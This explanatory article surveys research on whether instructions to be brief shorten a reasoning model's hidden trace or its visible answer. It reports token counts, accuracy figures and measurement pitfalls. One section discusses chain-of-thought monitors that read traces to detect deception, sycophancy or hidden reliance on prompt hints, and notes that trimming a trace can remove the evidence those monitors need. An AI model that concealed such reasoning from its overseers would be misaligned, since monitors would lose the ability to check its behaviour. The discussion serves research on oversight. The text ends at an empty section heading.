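# Private Reasoning or Visible Answer: What a Reasoning Model Shortens When Told to Be Brief

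## The private reasoning, the visible answer and how to measure a cut

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing before it gives an answer. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, credits OpenAI's 2024 model o1 with making the idea popular and counts most of today's language models as reasoning models. A reasoning model's output has two main parts. The first is the reasoning trace, which contains the working and which products usually hide or show only as a summary. The visible answer follows, addressed to the user. Both are made of tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and companies that sell access to models charge by the token.

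People often ask a model to be brief but seldom say whether to shorten its private reasoning or its visible answer. A shorter answer takes less time to read, while shorter reasoning saves money and waiting time but leaves less text for anyone checking how the model arrived at its answer.

### How markers divide the output

A language model generates the trace and the answer in the same way, one token at a time, as *State over Tokens* (2025) points out. Special markers separate the two. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the trace as the tokens between the markers and the main response as everything after them. In DeepSeek's models, the markers are an opening and a closing "think" tag.

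The two gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, have a more elaborate scheme. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each message carries a channel label that indicates its "intended visibility": "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for calls to tools and "final" for answers to the user. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) describes a typical use, in which the model writes freely in the analysis and final channels and the scoring program reads only the final one. More generally, a channel is either the trace or the visible answer, the two places where a reasoning model writes.

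The markers let software find the boundary between the reasoning and the answer, and hide the reasoning. They do not make a model reason better. Raschka calls them cosmetic, because developers could train the same model without them and would probably see similar scores.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full reasoning trace, although OpenAI advises developers to filter or summarise gpt-oss's raw traces before showing them to users. Companies that keep their weights private also withhold the raw traces. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw text. Developers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on recent models. OpenAI provides summaries on request, according to its equivalent guide, *Reasoning models*. This has limited what outsiders can study. Kwon and colleagues,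 for example, left out the Claude models and OpenAI's o-series because neither company supplied the traces.

Both companies bill hidden reasoning tokens as output, and Anthropic charges for the full trace even when it returns only a short summary or nothing. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that an output token costs the user the same whether or not the user can see it. In a sample usage record from OpenAI, 1,024 of a response's 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens, which leaves 162 for everything else. Halving those 162 would save 81 tokens, about as many as trimming the trace by 8%. Usage records like this one also let outsiders measure the length of a trace they cannot read.

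### Where a request for brevity can land

Someone reading on a phone who types "be brief" probably means the answer. A developer who pays for a million responses may use the same words to mean the combined length of the trace and the answer, and the trace may be most of that total.

A user can ask a model to shorten its reasoning specifically. Kwon and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for the sum of 10 and 5 and told it to use fewer than five words when reasoning. The first sentence of the reasoning trace was about the word limit and exceeded it. The visible answer was "15".

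Most requests name no target, and an example in OpenAI's guide shows one possible result. A user asks for the capital of France and says nothing about length. The summary of the reasoning runs to more than seventy words, several of them about being brief and avoiding "extra fluff", while the answer has six. The words about brevity refer to the answer, and the reasoning rambles. This is only an illustration, because it is a single documentation example and shows a summary instead of the raw trace.

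A brevity instruction also differs from a hard cap on total tokens, which stops the model when it reaches the limit. The model writes the trace first, so a tight cap leaves no room for the answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on school mathematics problems with a cap of 256 tokens. The trace averaged 256 tokens, the answer averaged zero, and accuracy was 8.4%. OpenAI warns customers that they could pay for reasoning and receive no visible text in this way.

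Agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, have further places to spend tokens, including interim text, the short messages they write for the user between tool calls. The developer guide for gpt-oss calls these messages preambles, and a passage quoted in *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a Hugging Face post, explains that they are for the end user, unlike the reasoning. Anthropic has a similar feature called progress updates. These are also written for the user but arrive in the same kind of block as the private reasoning, so a tally by block type would count them as part of the trace. Anthropic bills them at full length even when it shows only a summary.

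An agent's tool calls can take up more of its output than either its private reasoning or its visible answer. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) splits agents' output into thinking, messages and tool calls across five workloads. Qwen with reasoning switched on used 29.0–40.7% of its output for thinking. In four of the five workloads, it used 50.8–63.7% for tool calls, which left at most about a fifth for messages. Google's Gemma used 45.8–67.6% for thinking. If agents like these produce shorter output, the reduction may come from tool calls rather than from the reasoning or the answer.

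### Two measures of a cut

Let R0 and A0 be the lengths, in tokens, of the trace and the answer without a brevity instruction, and let R1 and A1 be their lengths with one. There are two reasonable ways to measure how much of the cut came from the answer.

The absorbed share is the fraction of all saved tokens that came out of one channel. For the answer:

absorbed share = (A0 − A1) / ((R0 − R1) + (A0 − A1))

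The proportional cut is the percentage by which one channel shrank relative to its own former length. For the answer:

proportional cut = (A0 − A1) / A0

Take an invented case in which the trace falls from 4,000 to 3,400 tokens and the answer from 500 to 200.

| | Before | After | Saved | Proportional cut | Absorbed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 4,000 | 3,400 | 600 | 15% | 67% |
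| Visible answer | 500 | 200 | 300 | 60% | 33% |
| Both | 4,500 | 3,600 | 900 | 20% | 100% |

The answer lost 60% of its length and the trace only 15%, but the trace accounts for two-thirds of the tokens saved. Which one was cut more therefore depends on the measure. The trace lost more tokens in total, which matters to whoever pays for them, while the answer lost a larger share of its length, which matters to whoever reads it.

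The measures disagree because the channels start at such different lengths. If both had shrunk by the same percentage, the answer's absorbed share would have equalled its share of the original output, 500 of 4,500 tokens, or 11%. The actual figure was 33%, three times as high, which indicates that the answer was cut by a larger percentage than the trace. But deleting the entire answer would save only 500 tokens, so the trace must account for most of the savings once it shrinks by more than 12.5%. A study of long traces that reports only absorbed shares will therefore tend to show the trace as the main source of savings, almost regardless of how much the answer was cut.

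The absorbed share also stops making sense when one channel grows. Suppose the answer fell to 200 tokens as before, but the trace rose to 4,100. The total saving would be 200 tokens, and the answer's share of it would be 150%. In such cases it is better to report the four lengths without the ratio.

Real figures of this kind are scarce, but *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) provides a set for a system that handles alarms. The saving came from giving the agents ready-made tools so they no longer had to write code for each alarm, not from asking them to be brief. The following figures are totals for the main agent and its sub-agent.

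| | Without tools | With tools | Proportional cut | Absorbed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 5,493 | 3,131 | 43% | 27% |
| Prose text | 1,794 | 1,426 | 21% | 4% |
| Code | 7,711 | 1,668 | 78% | 69% |

If code is left out of the count, thinking's share of the total reduction rises from 27% to 87%, even though thinking itself shrinks by 43% either way. This share is hard to interpret without knowing what the total includes.

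Some published results allow neither calculation. OpenAI plots the accuracy of gpt-oss against the average combined length of trace and answer, which shows how accuracy changes with total length but not how that length is divided between the two. Both measures require separate counts of reasoning and answer tokens, which Verma recommends recording wherever the format permits.

### How training treats the two parts

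Developers create reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, usually many times, and a program checks each answer. According to Raschka, the usual checkers are symbolic mathematics software for mathematics and compilers or unit tests for code. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the kinds of output that earned rewards more likely.

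*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known open recipe. For the R1-Zero version, the total reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight, one for accuracy and one for format, and the format part encouraged the model to put its reasoning inside the think tags. No part of the reward graded the reasoning itself. Responses grew longer over the course of training anyway, because longer working helped the model reach correct answers. (Many later recipes add a length penalty, a term that lowers the reward for longer outputs.)

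According to *State over Tokens*, training shapes the answer so that people or other programs can read it as a solution, whereas the trace only has to help produce that answer. A trace can therefore be repetitive or full of abandoned attempts without lowering the model's reward. It can also contain things that the answer leaves out, which is why overseers are interested in it.

### What an overseer might want

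A monitor is a person or model that reads a system's text to detect bad behaviour or hidden influences. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict "properties of interest about an agent's behavior". ("Chain of thought" is another name for the reasoning trace.) The property might be deception or something harmless, such as whether the model relied on a hint in the question. Monitors differ in what they can read. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists trace monitoring as one layer of defence, alongside behavioural testing and review of the code agents write. A brevity instruction can affect these layers differently, and an overseer might want at least three things from it.

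**A full trace** suits a monitor with access to the raw reasoning. For closed models, the developer generally runs that monitor. OpenAI compared monitors across 24 test environments and found that, in almost every setting, reading the trace worked substantially better than reading only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor. That is a reason to worry about any cut to the trace, although OpenAI varied how much the models reasoned and did not test requests to be brief. Even with a full trace, monitorability was very low in one test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

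Users, outside auditors and any program that receives only the final text need a shortened answer to still report what matters. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) objects that users tend to see only a "sanitized summary" of the reasoning, and argues that AI systems should be interpretable to the people who depend on them and to the auditors who evaluate them after release. A long private trace is little help to people who see only the answer if that answer omits a caveat they need. OpenAI also found a reason not to treat the answer as a substitute for the trace. When its researchers asked models follow-up questions about their own behaviour, the replies alone gave a monitor less information than the replies together with the new reasoning behind them.

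A trace trimmed only of redundant text would suit a human reviewer with hundreds of traces to read, or a developer who pays a monitoring model to read every token, but it is hard to decide what is redundant. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) offers a precise test. The researchers force the model to answer immediately at each step of the trace and note the last point at which that answer changes. Stopping there would leave the final answer the same, so they count every later reasoning token as one that could potentially be cut. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) instead looks at the model's confidence in each token. It finds confidence 3–20% higher in the answer than in the trace, and concludes that part of the trace is useful and the rest is "exploratory noise". But low confidence is weak evidence that text is useless, since a model may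 also be unsure when it drops a wrong approach for a right one.

Both tests treat reasoning as redundant if the model doesn't need it to reach its answer, but a monitor may still need that reasoning. Suppose a model settles on an answer early and then writes that it chose that answer because a note in the prompt gave it away. Deleting that sentence would not change the answer, so the forced-answer test would count it as redundant. Yet it may be the most useful sentence in the trace for a monitor checking whether the model relied on the note.

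## Experiments that ask for shorter reasoning or a shorter answer

The most direct experiment would give a reasoning model the same problems with and without the words "be brief", mention neither the trace nor the answer, and measure the length of both. No published study appears to have done this. Most researchers have asked for shorter reasoning and measured only the trace, or asked for a shorter answer and measured only the answer. The few who measured both either mentioned the reasoning in the prompt or imposed a hard cap instead of asking for brevity.

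### The closest experiments

Raindrop's *Think harder*, a blog post by a software company, comes closest to testing a plain request for brevity. Raindrop gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models three easy mathematics problems, such as counting the arrangements of the letters in MISSISSIPPI. Some requests included the sentence "Keep your reasoning brief", and others told the model to think hard and check its work. Raindrop placed the brevity sentence either in the user's message or in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. It also varied the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. It recorded total tokens and the providers' own counts of reasoning tokens, and subtracting the reasoning tokens from the total gives a rough length for the answer.

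Asking for brief reasoning usually lowered token use, even at settings meant to produce a lot of reasoning. The request saved more tokens when it was in the user's message than when it was in the system prompt in 22 of 26 combinations of model and effort setting. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, for example, the total was 552 tokens with the request in the user's message and 805 with it in the system prompt.

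A prompt about reasoning, such as "think hard", can mostly change the answer. On Claude Opus 5 at low effort, that prompt raised the total from 424 to 704 tokens, but reasoning tokens rose only from 42 to 54, so about 96% of the extra text was outside the reasoning. Raindrop explains this by saying that Opus "seems to spill more of its reasoning into the actual output". For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, half of the 108 extra tokens were in the reasoning.

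These numbers are small and come from three problems, and a model may divide the tokens it cuts under one request differently from the tokens it adds under the other. The totals may also include the prompt, in which case about a dozen of the extra tokens are the added instruction itself.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, capped only the reasoning but measured the length of both the reasoning and the visible solution. They gave 500 mathematics problems to small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its much larger R1. Their software stopped the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and then let the model write its solution. With a cap of 500 tokens, the whole response often still ran to 2,000 tokens or more, so the visible solution took up at least 1,500. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, responses were shorter overall. The models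 had presumably not finished working when the cap stopped them, and continued in the solution.

Unlike a cap, a request for brevity lets the model plan a shorter solution, so the same thing may not happen. But the result shows that a model can move its working from the reasoning trace to the visible answer, and a study that measures only the trace would count that as a reduction in reasoning.

### Prompts from before the split

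Before reasoning models, language models did any step-by-step work in the visible answer, so a request to be brief could only shorten that answer. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Renze and Guven for the simplest version, which adds "Be concise" to the question. Nayab and colleagues instead set a word limit for the answer.

*Stop Overthinking* (2025), another survey, collects the wording of later, more elaborate prompts. A method called TALE first prompts the model to estimate the minimum number of tokens a question needs, then to solve it in fewer tokens than that estimate. Chain of Draft limits each step of the working to five words. Other prompts restrict the style, for instance by allowing only numbers and equations or telling the model not to use proper grammar.

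*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compares many such prompts on mathematics questions and finds that they can shorten responses by up to 60%, relative to ordinary step-by-step prompting, without much loss of accuracy. On GPT-4o, the numbers-only and no-grammar prompts roughly halved the length and were about as accurate as "Be concise". Those two prompts worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B, and no prompt was best for every model.

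GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have no separate reasoning trace, so these reductions are cuts to visible text. They are not evidence of how a reasoning model would respond, because its trace is shaped by a different kind of training and is not written to please a reader.

### Asking for a concise trace

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEER*, tried a conciseness prompt on seven open-weight reasoning models. The models solved two sets of short Python programming problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP-Sanitized (378). In one condition, the researchers added this sentence to the system prompt: "Please provide your reasoning as concisely as possible ..."

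The lengths below are average tokens per problem on HumanEval. The last column gives the answer length without the conciseness prompt, which is the total length minus the trace length that Huang and colleagues report for their baseline runs.

| Model | Trace without prompt | Trace with prompt | Cut, HumanEval | Cut, MBPP | Answer without prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 3,640 | 3,063 | 15.9% | 0.2% | 381 |
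| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 3,839 | 3,464 | 9.8% | 20.9% | 388 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 3,282 | 2,890 | 11.9% | 6.1% | 387 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-32B | 3,136 | 2,610 | 16.8% | 19.0% | 403 |
| QwQ-32B | 2,363 | 2,236 | 5.4% | 7.8% | 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3,604 | 2,490 | 30.9% | 30.5% | 97 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 481 | 238 | 50.5% | 48.7% | 309 |

Every average fell, but the median cut was only 16% on HumanEval and 19% on MBPP. The model with the shortest traces, gpt-oss-20b, made by far the largest proportional cut. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because its developers built in a control for reasoning length, which most of the other models lack.

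Some of the smaller cuts may be noise. For DeepSeek-Qwen-7B on HumanEval, the paper gives two baseline lengths, 3,839 tokens in one table and 4,099 in another. This gap is about two-thirds as large as the cut credited to the prompt.

A lower average also need not mean terser reasoning. Some baseline traces hit the 16,384-token limit, and Huang and colleagues found that at least 86% of the outputs cut off there were stuck repeating the same text. If the prompt prevented a few of these loops, the average could fall while ordinary traces stayed as wordy as before.

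No model did worse on HumanEval with the prompt, and gpt-oss-20b solved eight more problems. On MBPP, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 5.6 percentage points for four of the seven models.

The traces could probably have shrunk much further without losing the main steps. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite them without repetition or low-value detail, and for most models the rewritten traces had less than a tenth of the original tokens. They treat this as a rough estimate of redundancy and do not claim that a model could solve the problems from the compressed traces.

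The conciseness test covers only the trace, so it cannot show how much of the total saving came from the answer. The baseline lengths do put bounds on it for some models. Qwen3-8B saved 1,114 tokens of reasoning per problem on HumanEval and normally wrote 97 tokens of answer. Even if the answer had disappeared, its absorbed share would have been only 8%. But gpt-oss-20b saved just 243 tokens of reasoning and normally wrote 309 tokens of answer. If that answer had halved, its absorbed share would have been 39%. (Halving may be optimistic, because much of the answer is code that has to run.)

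### Announcing a token limit

The instruction "as concisely as possible" leaves the model to decide how short that is, so a specific number might work better. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested a numerical limit on Qwen3-14B in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, using 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 questions on a wider range of subjects from MMLU-Pro, all multiple-choice. Their prompt gave a maximum number of tokens for the reasoning and told the model to "use a strategy appropriate for this budget". Nothing enforced the limit while the model wrote.

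| Announced limit | Median trace, GPQA | Within limit, GPQA | Median trace, MMLU-Pro | Within limit, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,487 | – | 1,094 | – |
| 512 | 3,741 | 1.9% | 885 | 23.6% |
| 2,048 | 3,647 | 29.6% | 881 | 77.5% |
| 8,192 | 3,699 | 90.6% | 929 | 96.4% |
| 16,384 | 3,925 | 99.2% | 905 | 99.6% |

The prompt shortened a typical trace by 12–17%, almost regardless of the token limit it stated. Even a limit of 16,384 tokens, more than three times the length of a normal GPQA trace, reduced the median length by an eighth. A limit of 512 tokens had only a slightly larger effect, and the median GPQA trace was still seven times the limit.

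Compliance is high at the larger limits mainly because most traces would have stayed within them anyway. In a separate set of runs without the prompt, 81% of GPQA traces finished within 8,192 tokens.

Carlon and colleagues measured how closely trace length followed the limit by calculating the slope of log trace length against log limit. A slope of 1 would mean that trace length grew in proportion to the limit, and a slope of 0 would mean that the limit had no effect. The slopes for Qwen3-14B were 0.012 on GPQA and 0.018 on MMLU-Pro. At those slopes, multiplying the limit by 32 lengthens the trace by about 4% on GPQA and 6% on MMLU-Pro.

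Carlon and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the announced limit, one of four possibilities, from the model's internal activations. The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning began, so the model had encoded the number. Once the model started to reason, their accuracy mostly fell to chance. This suggests that the model does not keep the limit encoded as it writes, although it may store the number in a form these classifiers could not detect.

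Another experiment separated the effect of the number from that of the words around it. Carlon and colleagues compared eight instructions with ordinary generation on the MMLU-Pro questions, running each question eight times per condition. They measured accuracy by stopping the reasoning at 512 tokens and taking the answer the model then rated most likely. If a run had already finished, they used the answer it gave.

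| Instruction | Median trace | Cut | Accuracy at 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,083 | – | 59.7% |
| Irrelevant number, 512 | 1,020 | 6% | 60.0% |
| Limit of 512, no other advice | 924 | 15% | 60.9% |
| Limit of 2,048, with advice on strategy | 921 | 15% | 60.5% |
| Limit of 512, with advice on strategy | 900 | 17% | 60.1% |
| Notice of a stop at exactly 2,048 | 900 | 17% | 60.7% |
| Limited budget, no number | 874 | 19% | 60.1% |
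| Notice of a stop at exactly 512 | 857 | 21% | 61.3% |
| Concise reasoning, early answer | 679 | 37% | 63.5% |

Telling the model that its budget was limited shortened the trace slightly more when the prompt didn't specify a number than when it did. The most effective instruction mentioned no number or budget: "Use a very concise reasoning strategy. Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly."

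That instruction also raised accuracy at the 512-token stop by 3.8 points. Part of the gain came from more runs having finished by then (36%, compared with 20% of ordinary runs). But accuracy also rose by 2.7 points in pairs of runs where neither had finished and both answered under the same prompt, so the first 512 tokens of reasoning had become more useful for reaching an answer. With a stop at 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was 1.0 point and could have been due to chance.

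For the two gpt-oss models, Carlon and colleagues varied the effort setting instead of the prompt. Answers from completed low- or medium-effort reasoning were 14.5–26.3 points more accurate than answers from high-effort reasoning stopped at the same length. At a fixed stop of 512 tokens, lower effort did better mostly because its reasoning had already finished. High effort could still be more accurate when the model had time to finish. The shorter reasoning also left some answers badly overconfident. After finishing at lower effort, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000 in 21–36% of cases, compared with 0.2–12% after interrupted high-effort reasoning.

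Carlon and colleagues told Qwen to reply with a single letter and counted only the tokens in its reasoning. The model could therefore save tokens only by reasoning more briefly, but it still cut the trace by less than a fifth when given a limit.

### The same rule in the trace and in the response

Kwon and colleagues used their ReasonIF benchmark to test whether models obeyed a rule when it applied to the reasoning trace and when it applied to the main response. They did not measure how much the models wrote. The benchmark has 300 questions in mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning, each paired with one of six types of rule: using a particular language, staying within a word limit, ending with a set disclaimer, writing in JSON (a structured data format), writing only in capitals or avoiding commas.

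On average, six open-weight models followed the rule in 15.6% of reasoning traces and 57.3% of responses. The largest Qwen3 model followed it most often in responses (78.7%), but in only 25.0% of reasoning traces.

Ambiguity about what counts as reasoning does not seem to explain the difference. Kwon and colleagues tested three models with a prompt that defined the reasoning as the text between the think tags, and compliance in the trace hardly changed.

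The averages combine rules that models found very easy and very hard to follow. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, while no model ever produced a trace in JSON or in capitals. Only 53 of the 300 questions had a word limit, so the overall figures of 15.6% and 57.3% mostly reflect other types of rule. Kwon and colleagues report lower compliance in the trace for all six types, so the direction of the result holds for word limits too.

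In the response condition, the prompt told the model to write out its reasoning in the main response, between special tags, and to apply the rule to that text. A word limit therefore restricted a visible explanation, and the model could still reason privately at any length before writing it. High compliance in this condition shows that models can produce a compact explanation, but not that they would shorten an ordinary answer when asked to be brief.

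The word limits make scores hard to compare between models. Kwon and colleagues wanted each limit to fall at the 20th percentile of a model's usual trace length, separately for each source of questions. A model that ignored the limit would then comply 20% of the time by chance. In the final benchmark, however, they gave every model the limits calculated for gpt-oss-120b, which usually had the shortest traces. A score of 20% is therefore the chance level only for gpt-oss-120b. A model that normally writes much longer traces could score close to zero by ignoring the limit, so even a score of 10% might mean that it shortened its traces in response to the limit.

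There is no equivalent baseline for the response. Even without any instruction, a written-out explanation may be shorter than gpt-oss-120b's traces, in which case some of the compliance would require no shortening.

A pass-or-fail score also misses partial cuts. If the limit is 800 words, a trace that shrinks from 3,000 words to 900 still fails. Low compliance in ReasonIF is therefore compatible with the reductions measured by Huang and colleagues and by Carlon and colleagues. In Carlon and colleagues' GPQA runs, a 512-token limit shortened the median trace by 17%, but only 1.9% of traces complied.

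Kwon and colleagues also found that models followed rules in the trace less often on harder questions. For each model, they correlated accuracy with compliance in the trace across the five sources of questions. The correlation averaged 0.784 across the six models, ranging from 0.387 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.991 for gpt-oss-20b. Harder questions lead to longer traces, which might by itself make rules harder to follow. After adjusting for trace length, the correlation remained positive for every model but fell to 0.101 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.335 for the largest Qwen3 model. Each correlation rests on only five data points, so the direction is more reliable than the exact values.

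A related benchmark had similar results. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that training for long reasoning often made models worse at following instructions on mathematics problems, especially as their outputs grew longer. Simple interventions partly restored instruction-following but reduced reasoning performance.

Giving the model a second chance helped somewhat. When a trace broke the rule, Kwon and colleagues showed the model its earlier output, pointed out the failure and asked the question again. Compliance in the trace rose by an average of 16.6 points but stayed below 45% for every model. The improvement was especially large for word limits. Kwon and colleagues caution that a model often reasons less on its second attempt because it already has its earlier work in front of it, so a trace may meet the limit without the model having become any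 better at being brief. (They also tried fine-tuning, with partial success.)

### Asking for a shorter answer

Experiments on visible text show larger cuts. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) uses prompts such as one that asks for the letter of a multiple-choice answer and a one-sentence explanation. Large models shortened their median response by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78, while small models shortened theirs by only 15%. The study attributes the difference to larger models being more sensitive to instructions.

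The 60% cut to visible text and the 12–17% cut to a reasoning trace come from different models, questions and prompts, so the gap between them doesn't measure how differently one model treats its reasoning and its answer. A one-sentence limit is also easier to meet than a token limit, because a model can detect the end of a sentence but has no running count of its tokens. An experiment that asked for one sentence of reasoning would make the comparison fairer.

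Reasoning models can nevertheless aim for a requested length when it applies to the answer. *LIFEBench* (2025) tests whether models write visible text of a requested length, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini tended to do best. This may be because they plan the text in the trace before writing it. To investigate, *LIFEBench* examined how Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned when asked for stories of 16, 1,024 and 8,192 words. The study used this model instead of some higher-scoring ones because its reasoning was available to read.

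If models do plan in this way, a limit on the answer could make the trace longer. A model asked for exactly 16 words might draft several versions in its trace and count the words in each. The user would get a shorter answer but could pay for more tokens overall. If an experiment recorded only the length of the answer, this would look like successful brevity.

Some developers already try to shorten only the answer. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026), a study of teams of coding agents, includes a "caveman" prompt as one of its baselines. The prompt tells every agent to drop articles, filler, pleasantries and hedging but keep the technical substance. According to the study, it is meant to shorten the visible answer and leave the reasoning trace intact. Confirming that it does so would require separate token counts for the trace and the answer.

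The prompt experiments suggest that asking for concise reasoning and an early answer works better than naming a token limit for shortening the trace. On most of the models tested, a reduction of 10–30% is more realistic than the halving seen with gpt-oss-20b. None of these prompts reliably sets the length. Qwen3-14B, for example, wrote about 3,700 tokens on a typical GPQA question whether the stated limit was 512 or 8,192.

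## Experiments that tell a model not to reason at all

The most extreme request for brevity is to give only the answer. A model that needs its working to solve problems then has to ignore the request, get more answers wrong or put the working somewhere else. Researchers have tested which of these happens, mostly using hybrid models, whose reasoning trace can be switched on or off. When it is switched off, the trace is empty or missing and the model goes straight to its visible answer.

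### Reasoning with the trace switched off

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash under six conditions. One left the thinking mode on. The other five turned it off, or down to "minimal" for Gemini, and differed in what accompanied the question:

- no further instruction
- "Think step by step"
- permission for a very short lead-in, but no explanation
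- the strict instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning"
- the opening words of an answer, which the researchers wrote into the reply for the model to continue (four models only)

The questions came from two yes/no benchmarks, two multiple-choice benchmarks and two sets of open-ended mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school) and MATH (competition level). Lei and colleagues used three measures:

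- The empty-thinking rate is the percentage of responses that contain a usable answer and no other text of substance.
- Question relevance scores how closely the text before the answer relates to the question. An embedding model turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists. A response with no such text scores 0.
- The explicit inference rate is the percentage of responses with at least one step of reasoning before the answer, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. GPT-5.5 judged this without knowing which model had written the text or whether the answer was right.

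The explicit inference rate matters most here, because text that only restates the question can also score high on relevance. Five human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5 on an average of 98.8% of 600 responses. The table gives the explicit inference rate across all six models.

| Question type | Thinking off | Thinking off, strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
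| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

On open-ended problems, models almost always kept reasoning when their thinking mode was switched off. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its responses. Lei and colleagues call this "thinking inertia".

To test whether the differences between question types came from difficulty, the researchers rewrote one set of numerical multiple-choice questions as yes/no and open-ended questions and gave all three versions to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The model gave only the answer to 10.5% of the multiple-choice versions, 62.5% of the yes/no versions and none of the open-ended ones. Unlike the open-ended version, which requires the model to produce an answer, the yes/no version proposes one for it to check. The rate also varied by subject on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where Qwen3-32B gave only the answer to 95.5% of humanities questions and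 36.4% of science and mathematics questions.

### What it costs to obey

On open-ended problems, the strict instruction raised the average empty-thinking rate from near zero to roughly 40% and lowered average accuracy by about 15 percentage points. These averages cover the five models whose thinking can be turned off completely, but they don't represent any of the five well. The table shows accuracy changes in percentage points relative to thinking off with no further instruction.

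| Model | Answer only, GSM8K | Accuracy change | Answer only, MATH | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

The smallest and largest Qwen models ignored the instruction and kept their accuracy. The other three obeyed it to varying degrees and got many more answers wrong. Their accuracy would probably have held up if they had just moved their reasoning somewhere hidden, so the drop suggests that much of the reasoning disappeared.

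Writing the start of the answer for the model had an even larger effect. Average accuracy on open-ended problems fell from 83.8% to 32.8% across the four models tested this way, although some of them ran on different software or a smaller sample than in other conditions. Only the first answer counted towards accuracy, so later reasoning didn't help, but models often did it anyway. Qwen3-4B did so in 98.9% of its open-ended responses. Qwen3-235B once wrote a whole calculation inside the box meant for the answer. In another response, it answered "yes", compared the leg span of a crab with the size of a mattress, and corrected itself to "no".

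### How much of the trace moves into the answer

Reasoning that appears in the answer when the trace is off has not necessarily moved there from the trace, because models often show some working in their answers anyway. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, provide a rough way to estimate how much has moved. They measured the average output of Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off on two sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH500 and AIME24) and on GPQA's science questions. They also ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode.

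| Benchmark | Tokens, thinking on | Tokens, thinking off | Tokens, older model | Accuracy, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4,384 | 958 | 703 | 92.8% | 82.9% |
| AIME24 | 11,395 | 4,062 | 1,729 | 63.3% | 24.0% |
| GPQA | 7,451 | 1,365 | 775 | 59.1% | 47.9% |

Switching thinking off cut the total output by 64–82%, so most of the trace's length disappeared. If the older model's output is the length of an ordinary answer, Qwen3-8B's visible answers had 255 to 2,332 extra tokens, or 7–24% of the missing trace. That assumption is shaky, because the two models differ in more than their thinking modes. But the estimate suggests that the visible answer replaces only part of the trace, and accuracy falls accordingly. On MATH500, counting only the trace would give a cut of 100%, although the total output fell by 78%.

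The extra text contains reasoning. Wang and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b to classify responses from three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking off. It labeled 92–100% of them as containing reasoning outside the empty trace. Some included the "wait" and "hmm" typical of a trace. However, the prompt in the paper's worked example includes the instruction to "reason step by step". If the other prompts did too, the models were following an instruction when they showed their working.

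Wang and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison by training two copies of the same base model, the first only on direct answers and the second on a mixture of direct answers and reasoning traces. With thinking off, the second copy wrote 2,971 tokens per MATH500 problem, compared with 430 for the first. It was also more accurate, at 77% compared with 53%. Training on reasoning traces had therefore made the visible answers much longer. The gap was far smaller on AIME24, where the second copy wrote 854 tokens and the first wrote 583.

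### Closing the trace by force

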